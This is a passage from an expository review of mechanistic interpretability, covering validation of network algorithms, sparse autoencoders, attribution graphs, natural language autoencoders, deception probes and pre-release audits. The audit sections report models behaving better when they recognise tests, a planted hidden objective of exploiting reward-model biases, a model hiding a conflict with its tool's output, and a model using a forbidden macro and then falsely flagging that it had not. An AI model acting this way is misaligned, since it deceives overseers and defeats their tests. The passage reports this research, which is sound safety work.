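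The two accounts may also be versions of a more general procedure. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 9 + 5 = 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by either 3 or 4. On a 12-hour clock, the hours 2, 5, 8 and 11 leave 2 when divided by 3, and the hours 2, 6 and 10 leave 2 when divided by 4, so the answer must be 2. Each circle in a network similarly narrows the answer to a group of candidates, though only approximately, and the circles together single out one.

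Whether two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends on how detailed the description is. McCracken and colleagues point out that two programs can both carry out a breadth-first search even if one uses a linked list and the other a queue. But a general account can also be wrong. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues extended the angle account to a family of mathematical operations, including rearrangements of a list. Dashiell Stander and colleagues then analysed networks trained in the same way on rearrangements and found a different mechanism.

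### Valid methods that aren't in the textbook

People would probably add two numbers as usual, with carries, and subtract 113 if the sum was 113 or more. The small transformer used trigonometry instead, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers understood its strategy only in retrospect. Yet the strategy is sound, since anyone can prove with the formulas above that adding angles gives the right answer for every pair of numbers.

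A validator therefore has to check separately whether a model's algorithm matches the accepted method and whether it is valid, meaning that it gives correct answers for every input it is meant to handle. The clock algorithm is valid but doesn't match the textbook method. The pizza algorithm with a single circle is invalid because it fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, though using several circles can make it reliable. A model could also match its field's theory and be wrong. For example, a model that had accurately learned why surgeons once preferred radical mastectomy would have given bad advice.

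A match with an expert's method is still useful, because experts usually know where their own methods fail. If the algorithm is unfamiliar, someone has to find its weak points from scratch, as Zhong and colleagues did with opposite numbers.

A larger model may come closer to the textbook method. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, answers questions about hours, days and months. To find the month five months after September, the model computes 9 + 5 = 14 by ordinary base-10 addition and then converts 14 to February, as a person might. But within the addition step, it represents numbers with repeating wave patterns, much as the small networks do, so the details of at least that step differ from the textbook method.

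### Checking an interpretation step by step

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose four conditions, or axioms, that an account of a network's steps should meet. They divide the network and the proposed algorithm into the same number of steps. They also define one translation from activations to the algorithm's variables and another from the variables back to activations. For nearly all inputs, the following should then hold:

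- After each step, the translated activations equal what the algorithm has computed so far from the original input.
- Each step of the algorithm, starting from the network's own translated activations, correctly predicts the activations that come next.
- The network's answer stays the same if the algorithm carries out all the steps up to some point and the network does the rest.
- The network's answer stays the same if the algorithm carries out any single step.

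Errors can accumulate across steps, so checking single steps is not enough. If each of 20 steps is wrong for a different 1% of inputs, the whole account is wrong for 20% of inputs. Palumbo and colleagues note that Nanda and colleagues tested only single steps.

Their main example is a logic problem called 2-SAT. A formula such as (x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂) is satisfiable if some choice of true or false for each variable makes every bracket true. They trained a two-layer transformer to tell whether formulas with ten brackets and up to five variables are satisfiable. Half of the formulas were, and the model was right 99.76% of the time.

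The first layer parses the formula. At the second item in each bracket, the network attends mainly to that bracket's two items and combines them into a representation of the whole bracket. The second layer then evaluates the formula. Only 34 of its 512 hidden units matter, and each responds to formulas that are true under particular assignments of the variables. If any of these units is strongly active, the network answers "satisfiable".

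Five variables have only 2⁵ = 32 possible assignments, so the network can in effect try them all. Computer scientists have much faster methods, which they would need for 50 variables, where there are about 10¹⁵ assignments. Once again the network uses a valid method that an expert would not choose. Knowing the method also shows that it can't work for much larger formulas, which no test on five variables could reveal.

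Palumbo and colleagues compared two descriptions of the 34 units. In the simple description, a unit is on if the formula is true under at least one assignment on a list. The detailed description uses decision trees, because some assignments make a unit less active. The table gives upper 95% limits on the error rates.

| Error | Simple description | Detailed description |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction of which units are on | 30.9% | 18.2% |
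| Network's answer changes when the algorithm replaces everything up to these units | 0.29% | 1.3% |

The simple description preserves the network's answers better but predicts what the units do less accurately, so anyone who checked only the outputs would have chosen the less faithful account.

Even the detailed description leaves out how strongly each unit is active, since it uses only true-or-false values. That strength evidently matters, because the replacement works well only if the researchers set every "on" unit to an activation of 2, although they count anything above 0.5 as on. Without this boost, about a quarter of the network's answers changed.

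The results also depend on what counts as agreement. For the parser, the algorithm's list of brackets matched the network's on all 80,000 test formulas, which by the 3/n rule gives an error limit of about 0.004%. This counts (x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or x₀) as the same bracket, which is reasonable here because the order makes no logical difference. If the order had to match too, the error limit would be 85%.

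The choice is more troubling for modular addition, which Palumbo and colleagues also re-examined. The clock account passed all four conditions with no errors, but for the middle step the team had counted two intermediate states as equal whenever they had the same effect on the rest of the computation. When the team compared the values themselves, rounded to one decimal place, the account failed on every input. Passing the lenient comparison therefore can't settle the dispute about how the network combines the two numbers.

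### A wider standard of evaluation

The four conditions concern accuracy, but an accurate interpretation may apply to only one copy of a network or be too complicated for anyone to use. Barez and colleagues propose a framework with five dimensions:

| Dimension | What researchers should measure |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether the importance assigned to a component agrees with the effect of changing it |
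| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the identified components account for |
| Stability | Whether the finding survives new random seeds, different settings and reworded inputs |
| Causal validity | Whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour |
| Human interpretability | Whether people can predict or repair the model better with the explanation than without it |

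Several of these have simple formulas. For example,

necessity = 1 − (performance without the components / normal performance),

sufficiency = performance with only the components / normal performance.

In Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention network, which was always right when intact, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three circles gave 91.4%, so their sufficiency measured by accuracy is 0.33 and 0.91. Necessity is harder to interpret, because large networks often have several parts that can do the same job. Removing one may change nothing, in which case its necessity score is zero even if the network normally relies on it.

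Barez and colleagues want researchers to fix the behaviour and test cases in advance, and to compare the result with baselines such as randomly chosen components. They also want researchers to report all five dimensions, including failures, because published work often relies on selected examples. Work on modular addition shows why stability is one of these dimensions. Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same mechanism with other seeds, depths and moduli, but Zhong and colleagues got different results when they changed how attention worked.

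The framework doesn't set a passing score. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that any threshold may lack a theoretical basis and that measuring all five dimensions may require too many resources for large studies. A bank's validator could use the framework to choose what evidence to request, but can't yet use it to decide whether an interpretation passes.

### From an explanation to a proof

A correct explanation should make a network easier to reason about. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of small networks, whereas certificates of monotonicity guarantee the direction of an effect.

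Researchers trained 151 networks to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. On average, the networks were right for 99.92% of all inputs. Each network uses a single attention step, which gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it. It then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. Given 40, 39, 39 and 39, it puts 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53%, of the weight on the 40. The researchers also found that copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of inputs.

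There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so running the network on all of them is one valid proof. Shorter proofs use the explanation to skip most of this work. For example, the order of the numbers hardly affects the network, so a proof that allows for this small effect can cover all inputs by checking only those with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other.

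| Proof | Computer operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat attention and copying separately | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The figures are averages over the 151 networks. Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies, and the shorter ones generally gave weaker guarantees. Some guaranteed a minimum accuracy of almost zero.

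The guarantees weaken because the explanation is not exact. Each part of the network contains small irregularities that look like noise. In practice these do little harm, but a proof that doesn't examine them individually must assume they combine in the worst possible way. The worst-case error grows quickly as more parts interact. Gross and colleagues regard this as a key obstacle, and it would be much worse in a network with hundreds of parts than in one with a single attention step.

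These proofs establish a model's accuracy, which is a fact about its outputs. They also give indirect evidence about its reasoning, because a mistaken account of the mechanism is unlikely to yield a short proof with a strong guarantee. Gross and colleagues found suggestive evidence of this link. Among proofs of similar length, those based on more faithful explanations gave stronger guarantees.

### When too many explanations pass

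Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests single out one explanation. They trained tiny networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The XOR network had two hidden layers of three units each, so they could examine every possible sub-network and every way of assigning logical operations to its units.

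Many incompatible explanations of the network passed the tests perfectly. Several different sub-networks reproduced the full network's answers without error, and there were several ways to interpret what the units in each one compute. The researchers also started from candidate algorithms and looked for them inside the network. More than one algorithm had an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, and the same algorithm fitted in more than one place.

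For example, suppose a unit adds two inputs, A and B, that are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes "A or B" if we count 1 and above as "true", and "A and B" if we count only 2 as "true". Both readings are correct for all four possible inputs. The rest of the network rules out some combinations of readings, but in these experiments several complete explanations remained.

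XOR has only four inputs, so few cases can expose a false explanation. A task with thousands of inputs should rule out more false explanations, but only up to a point. Modular addition has 12,769 inputs, and researchers still disagree about how networks compute it.

Another reply is that an explanation needn't be unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control the network. That may satisfy an engineer who wants to correct a fault, but it is less satisfactory for a validator who has to say whether the model's steps match those used in the field, because one adequate explanation may match them while another does not.

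Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that every network has a single true explanation, given by the computations it performs on its internal representations. If so, at most one of two conflicting explanations can be right, but researchers would still need stricter tests to find out which one, if either.

Causal abstraction faces a more general objection. In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that almost any network can be matched to any algorithm if there are no restrictions on how activations map to the algorithm's variables, because the mapping can then do the computation itself.

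Suppose a network for the 12-hour clock has received 9 and 5 but has not yet added them. A researcher rewrites this pair as "sum 2, first number 9", which contains the same information. The researcher then replaces the sum with 7, taken from a run on 3 + 4, and translates back into a pair of numbers. The first number is still 9, so the second must be 10, because 9 + 10 = 19, which is 7 on the clock. The network then adds 9 and 10 and outputs 7, as predicted. The test therefore appears to find the sum at a point where the network had not added anything.

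The usual remedy is to allow only simple mappings, most often linear ones. A linear mapping can't compute the sum itself, because the sum's position on a circle depends on products of the coordinates of 9 and 5. If a linear mapping finds the sum at some layer, the network must already have done the multiplication. Palumbo and colleagues used linear mappings for modular addition. But this restriction assumes that networks store information in a simple form, and if a network doesn't, the test will reject a true explanation.

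Researchers can add other requirements that don't depend on this assumption. They can fit the mapping on some inputs and test it on others, then repeat the procedure on a network with random weights, where the mapping should fail if the test is sound. They can require the intermediate values to agree at every step, as Palumbo and colleagues do, instead of checking only the final answer after a swap. An explanation is also more credible if it predicts something surprising that nobody used to build it. The pizza algorithm predicts that a network reduced to one circle will fail on numbers opposite each other on the circle, and an explanation that only fitted the intact network's correct answers would have given no reason to expect this failure.

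## Looking inside large language models

The methods that worked for modular addition depend on a precisely defined task and a fairly small set of inputs. A large language model has neither, and nobody has yet fully explained how one works, or even how one handles a single subject such as medicine. Researchers instead trace a single answer or look for a single concept. Either way, they need to turn an activation, which may contain thousands of numbers, into something a person can read.

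### A dictionary for activations

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so its value has no clear meaning. One explanation is *superposition*. The model needs more concepts than it has units, so it represents each concept as a pattern across many units and lets the patterns overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to recover these patterns. It rewrites an activation h as a list of strengths f, one for each item in a large dictionary, and then rebuilds the activation from the list:

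f = max(0, Wh + b), ĥ = Df + d.

The dictionary items are called *features*, and each column of D holds the pattern for one of them. Training adjusts W, D, b and d to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding. The second penalises long lists, and λ sets the balance between them.

For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, (2, 2), and the dictionary contains the patterns A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.71, 0.71). The SAE can rebuild the activation as 2A + 2B, with strengths that add up to 4, or as about 2.8C. Training favours C because the total strength is lower. But the model may use A and B as separate quantities that tend to occur together. If so, 2.8C is a less faithful description of what the model computes, even though it is shorter.

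In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. The largest had 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active at a time, and these explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations. To name a feature, researchers read the texts that activate it most strongly. They then test the name by raising or suppressing the feature. When Templeton and colleagues raised a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

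The name a researcher gives to a unit in a model can fit every text the researcher has read and still be wrong. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model with a unit that affects whether it chooses a masculine word. If all the doctors in the sample are men and all the men are doctors, the unit could stand for "doctor" or for "male". The model is biased if the unit stands for "doctor" and correct if it stands for "male", and a researcher can tell which only from texts about female doctors or men in other jobs.

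Features have helped explain some wrong answers. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave 129 two-choice questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered all of them correctly. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They found that features for harm interacted with a feature for refusal, which kept the model's attention away from the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. A behavioural test would have shown the drop in accuracy, but not that the model could still answer correctly with this feature suppressed.

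### What the dictionary misses

Two SAEs can give different dictionaries for the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed and found that two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of them. The training text matters too. Lee and colleagues cite a refusal feature that researchers found with an SAE trained on chat conversations, but not with one trained on ordinary web pages. A validator who finds no feature for a patient's race therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't represent race.

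The part of the activation that an SAE fails to rebuild also matters more to the model's ability than one would expect from the percentages. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones at a single layer, the model usually predicts text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This was a rough extrapolation in a forum comment about the SAEs of 2024.

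SAEs have also done poorly on some practical tasks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team expected that a classifier built on a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary linear probe. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues, December 2025) reports that this was mostly false. Attempts to use SAEs to remove knowledge from a model were also disappointing. The team still finds SAEs useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for.

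### Tracing a single answer

An attribution graph is a diagram of how features influence one another while a model produces one particular word. Anthropic's researchers built such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). They start with a *transcoder*, which resembles an SAE but predicts the output of a part of the network from its input, using only a few features. They replace these parts of the model with transcoders so they can follow features instead of individual units.

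The replacement is only approximate, so for each prompt the researchers add the transcoders' errors back as "error" nodes in the graph. This makes the output exactly match the original model's. They also fix the model's attention, which determines the earlier words it draws on, at its values from the original run. One feature's direct effect on another is then its activation multiplied by a connection weight, so a feature with activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2. The researchers remove the weak connections, group similar features and interpret the remaining graph.

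For a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph shows features for Texas leading to features for Austin. To test this by activation patching, the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, and the model answered Sacramento.

One of their cases comes close to checking a model against domain theory. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache, pain in the upper right abdomen and mildly abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model suggested visual disturbances. Its graph contained features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition that can cause visual disturbances, although the term appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested loss of appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder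 problem.

A doctor would recognise this route from findings to diagnosis to the next question. The experiment shows that the diagnosis affected the answer in this case, but not how often the model reasons this way or whether it would do so for a patient with less typical symptoms.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, a graph covers a small part of the computation, and a person may need hours to understand one for a prompt of a few dozen words. Because the method holds the model's attention patterns fixed, it also can't explain why the model drew on one word and not another, which is sometimes the essential step. A bank could use such graphs to investigate a few disputed decisions, but reviewing a million this way would be impractical.

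### How language models add

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, according to its attribution graph. One path estimates the size of the sum. The other uses only the last digits to determine that the sum ends in 5, as it does whenever a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. If the estimate is from 88 to 97, the answer is 95, because it is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

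When the researchers asked the model how it got this answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The model had presumably learned that explanation from text written by people, and its actual method from practice at predicting the right number.

The two-path method doesn't match the textbook algorithm, but it is valid as long as the estimate is good enough to leave one candidate. If the estimate were too high, say 98 to 107, the same procedure would give 105. This suggests that testers should look for errors of exactly ten, which should be common among the model's mistakes. The same last-digit features appeared in texts that don't look like arithmetic, such as a list of references in which the model had to work out the year of a journal's 36th volume. So the model had not just memorised the sum as a question and answer.

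In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual units in other language models and reached a similar conclusion. They describe a "bag of heuristics", in which each unit responds to a simple pattern. For example, one unit is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and others respond to a particular last digit. Each unit raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern, and the correct answer usually ends up with the highest score. Switching off the units whose patterns fitted a particular problem harmed the model's answer more than switching off the same number of other units.

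Whether this counts as an algorithm is partly a matter of definition, since a rule that combines a range with a last digit can be exact. But a set of overlapping heuristics is much harder to validate than the provably correct angle formulas of the small networks. A validator has to check that the heuristics overlap correctly for every input, and no short argument shows that they do.

### Predicting which steps are wrong

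In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues at Meta (2025) tried to use attribution graphs without a person having to read them. They built a graph for each step of solutions written by Llama 3.1 8B and reduced each graph to statistics, such as how many features were active and how strongly they were connected. They then trained a classifier on these statistics to tell correct steps from incorrect ones.

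The classifier did better than methods that use only the model's outputs or its raw activations. Its AUC was about 0.92 on artificial arithmetic problems but only about 0.70 on school word problems. It also transferred poorly between types of problem, because mistakes in logic and mistakes in arithmetic leave different traces in the graph. Building such a detector for another field would therefore require a large collection of reasoning steps from that field that experts had already marked as right or wrong.

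The graphs can also help identify the cause of an error. In one example, the model multiplied before finishing the addition inside the brackets, and a feature related to multiplication had become active too early. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model solved the problem correctly. The domain theory here is just the order of operations, so there was no doubt about which step was wrong.

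### Monitors that run all the time

An activation monitor checks a model's activations while the model is in use and raises an alarm when it finds a particular pattern. Most monitors are linear probes, which compute a score s = w·h + b from the activation vector h and raise an alarm if s exceeds a threshold. This takes almost no extra compute because the model computes h anyway. Developers train the weights w on labelled examples, then measure how many bad cases the monitor catches and how many harmless ones it flags.

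In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained monitors to detect deception from the activations of a model with 70 billion weights. The training examples were simple, such as activations recorded when the model was told to be honest or to lie. In more realistic tests, including one in which the model concealed insider trading, the monitors' AUC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats, they caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

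Even a monitor this accurate can raise mostly false alarms when deception is rare. Suppose a model writes a million responses a day and 100 of them are deceptive. The monitor catches about 97 of these but also flags about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. People or other models must then review the flagged responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered the monitor's performance insufficient as a robust defence.

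A monitor only detects what its developers trained it to detect. A deception monitor would not have flagged the asthma rule, because a model that has learned that asthma is protective isn't being deceptive when it predicts accordingly.

### Turning an activation into text and back

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a tool that doesn't require researchers to choose the concept beforehand. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues used two modified copies of the model under study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One copy receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the activation accurately, so the description has to carry information about it.

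The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is R² for a whole activation:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Before the main training, the researchers taught both copies using summaries of texts, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. The finished natural language autoencoders (NLAs) scored 0.6 to 0.8.

The text could score highly without meaning what it appears to mean, because the two copies could develop a private code. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. In some early experiments without the preparatory summaries, the score went up while the text turned into nonsense.

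NLAs also produce false statements. For a passage about Korean history, one description mentioned a historical source that didn't appear in the passage. General statements about a text's theme were right more often than specific details, and statements that recurred across neighbouring words were more reliable than isolated ones. On average, deleting true statements harmed the rebuilding more than deleting false ones, but this can't show whether a given statement is true.

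A serious gap in these checks is that researchers have nothing to compare with a statement about what the model was thinking, whereas they can compare a statement about the passage with the passage itself. The describing copy is a capable language model, so it could infer a plausible thought that the activation doesn't contain.

Editing the descriptions gives better evidence. When Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model of early 2026, was completing a rhyme for "grab it", the NLA's description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted both versions of the description back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then ended the poem with "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time. Replacing the activation outright had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it did affect the older Claude 3.5 Haiku.

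In another test, Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its instructions included a note that even numbers earned a reward. It nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description increased the share of odd answers, and by more than a random change of activation did. The edit did not include the word "odd", so the result suggests that the description had captured a reason for the choice and not just the choice. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the public version of the model.

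Anthropic's Jacobian lens is a simpler tool that may be less prone to invention, because it uses only one linear map per layer to turn an activation into a list of words. The list is harder to interpret than a paragraph. Each map is based on how small changes in the activation would affect the model's later output, averaged over many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that an improved version is better at finding the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning, though they describe their findings as preliminary.

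NLAs also take a lot of computation. Training one for Gemma 3 27B, an open model of moderate size, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The trained NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so using it on every word of a conversation becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. It is better suited to investigating a few suspicious cases than to constant monitoring.

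### The search for a planted objective

Tools like these are hard to evaluate on ordinary models because nobody knows the right answer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) therefore built a model whose hidden objective they knew. They first trained it on documents about a fictional study that listed 52 biases in reward models, which are the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. According to the documents, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit many of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

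Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), searches of the data and cleverly chosen conversations. The fourth could only talk to the model and failed. This shows the value of access, but because the successful teams had both weights and data, it doesn't show how much examining the model's internals contributed.

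Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later separated the two by having AI agents investigate another version of the model with different combinations of tools. Agents with an NLA could find the objective without any training data, even though the NLA had not been trained on the documents about the fictional study. SAEs trained on the same general text didn't help, because they had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

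The advantage disappeared when agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, because a search for "reward model" turned up the fictional study almost immediately. The result also depended on which layer the NLA described. Descriptions from an NLA trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network covered individual biases but not the reward model, so an auditor who had chosen that layer would have missed the main point.

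The exercise also favoured a tool that works in words. The model was trained on documents that named its objective, so the NLA had a phrase to find. No such documents describe a shortcut like the letters on an X-ray, and a model may rely on one without having any words for it.

### Audits of models before release

Anthropic has used interpretability to help decide whether its newest models are safe to release. When it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When researchers subtracted from its activations a pattern associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%, so the model had scored 0% partly because it recognised the tests.

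The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 the following year used NLAs. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the user had written anything to suggest it beyond small, misleading cues. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They confirmed the hypothesis by searching the training data and finding such examples.

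In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the auditors had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this, because features for "ends in 91" outweighed those for the tool's "ends in 92".

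A test that checked only the number would have marked this response correct, but the user would have wrongly believed that the tool had confirmed the answer. On a harder problem, where the tool was right and the model's own estimate was wrong, the same behavior would produce a wrong answer and a false claim that the tool had confirmed it.

The auditors also used NLAs to see whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. They sampled 50 points in each response and counted the response if the NLA's description of any point referred to an evaluation. This happened in 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 sets of tests, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion. The rate fell, as expected, when the researchers made the tests more realistic. The count is not reliable,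 though. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the measured rate of suspicion was lower than the rate the model expressed openly, because the 50 points mostly missed the relevant passage.

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's safety document for that model, reports a similar finding. The model used a macro after being told not to, then set a variable to indicate that it had used none. The NLA's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, but the model's written reasoning did not.

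Outside reviewers have been more cautious about what such audits establish. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to exist without the company knowing. It based this argument on experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training and the training methods themselves, as well as the assessment of the finished models. Among the limitations, it listed the possibility that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

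Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the argument on behalf of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

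Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and it relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. METR had received other materials for an earlier report on Opus 4.6, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear, with some places where more analysis would help. Outsiders could not repeat the interpretability work in either review, although a bank's independent validator would expect to do so with a credit model.

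### One worrying thought or a whole line of reasoning

Most of these audits look for a particular kind of thought, such as an intention to deceive or a suspicion of being tested. One well-supported case is enough to show that the thought occurs, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. In *Whatever the Odds*, Henry (2026) quotes Nanda's view that interpretability may demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little".

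Validating a line of reasoning against domain theory requires more. For the pregnant patient, a validator would first need doctors to list the findings that should lead to a diagnosis of pre-eclampsia. The validator would then have to show that the model represents each finding, that the diagnosis depends on the findings in the right direction, and that the recommendation depends on the diagnosis. These results would have to hold for many patients, including unusual ones. Finally, the validator would have to rule out other influences on the answer, such as the patient's insurance or the style of the doctor's notes.

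The last step is the hardest with current tools. If an SAE or NLA leaves 20% to 40% of the variation in an activation unexplained, a shortcut could be in the unexplained part. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that NLAs show what an activation contains at one point, not the algorithm that connects one point to the next. Attribution graphs show connections, but only for one prompt at a time.

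A validator can still combine these tools with direct tests. If an NLA or a graph suggests that a model relies on a patient's insurance, the validator can change the insurance in a few thousand records and count how often the diagnosis changes. The evidence about the shortcut comes from the altered records, so the tool's explanation only needs to suggest what to alter and doesn't have to be complete.

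### The laboratories change their aims

The two best-known industrial teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team describes near-complete reverse-engineering as still far out of reach, and regrets spending much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs rebuild activations without knowing what accuracy would be useful. The team now chooses a measurable task connected to safety and uses the simplest method that works. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gives the Sonnet 4.5 audit as a good example of this approach, because subtracting a single pattern worked better there than more complex methods.

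Anthropic's team followed a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explains that the team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but now concentrates on research likely to improve safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misaligned thoughts that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey mentions cases in which AI systems, including Claude, attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. The team also expects the text that models write to become less informative about their thinking. It will continue some basic research on how models think and generalise.

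These priorities are sensible for a company deciding whether to release a model next month, but less helpful to a hospital or a bank. A tool for finding deception or tracing strange behavior to its training data may never be tested on whether it can show that a model weighs symptoms as doctors do, and the laboratories have no particular reason to build and test one for that purpose.

Critics also doubt that the narrower aim will serve science well. One reply to the DeepMind post argues that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton could not have predicted what mechanics would be useful for. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later forum essay, argues that judging methods by practical results favors work that beats simpler methods over work that adds to understanding. It calls NLAs a failure on both counts, because nobody can trace which part of an activation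 produced a description, and the description may be invented. The criticism of the mechanism is fair, but NLAs did help to find faulty training data.

Researchers also have a technical reason to keep seeking fuller explanations. The disappointing results came largely from SAEs, and the problem may be their dictionaries rather than the goal itself. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Transluce, studied the model's own units instead. Using a better attribution method, they found that about a hundred units were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. On questions like the one about Dallas, small groups of units corresponded to steps such as finding the state a city is in, and changing those units changed the answer.

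Individual units are parts of the model itself, so a validator who studies them doesn't need a second network, which might merge two concepts, leave something out or change with its random seed. But units that respond to several unrelated things are still hard to name, and grammar and state capitals are much simpler than a diagnosis or a credit decision. Nobody has yet shown that a graph of units for such a decision would be small enough for an expert to read.

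## Written reasoning and machine-checked proofs

An expert can read a language model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, without special tools. For example, a model asked about a mortgage application might write that the repayments would take 48% of the applicant's income, that the bank's limit is 40%, and that the bank should therefore refuse.

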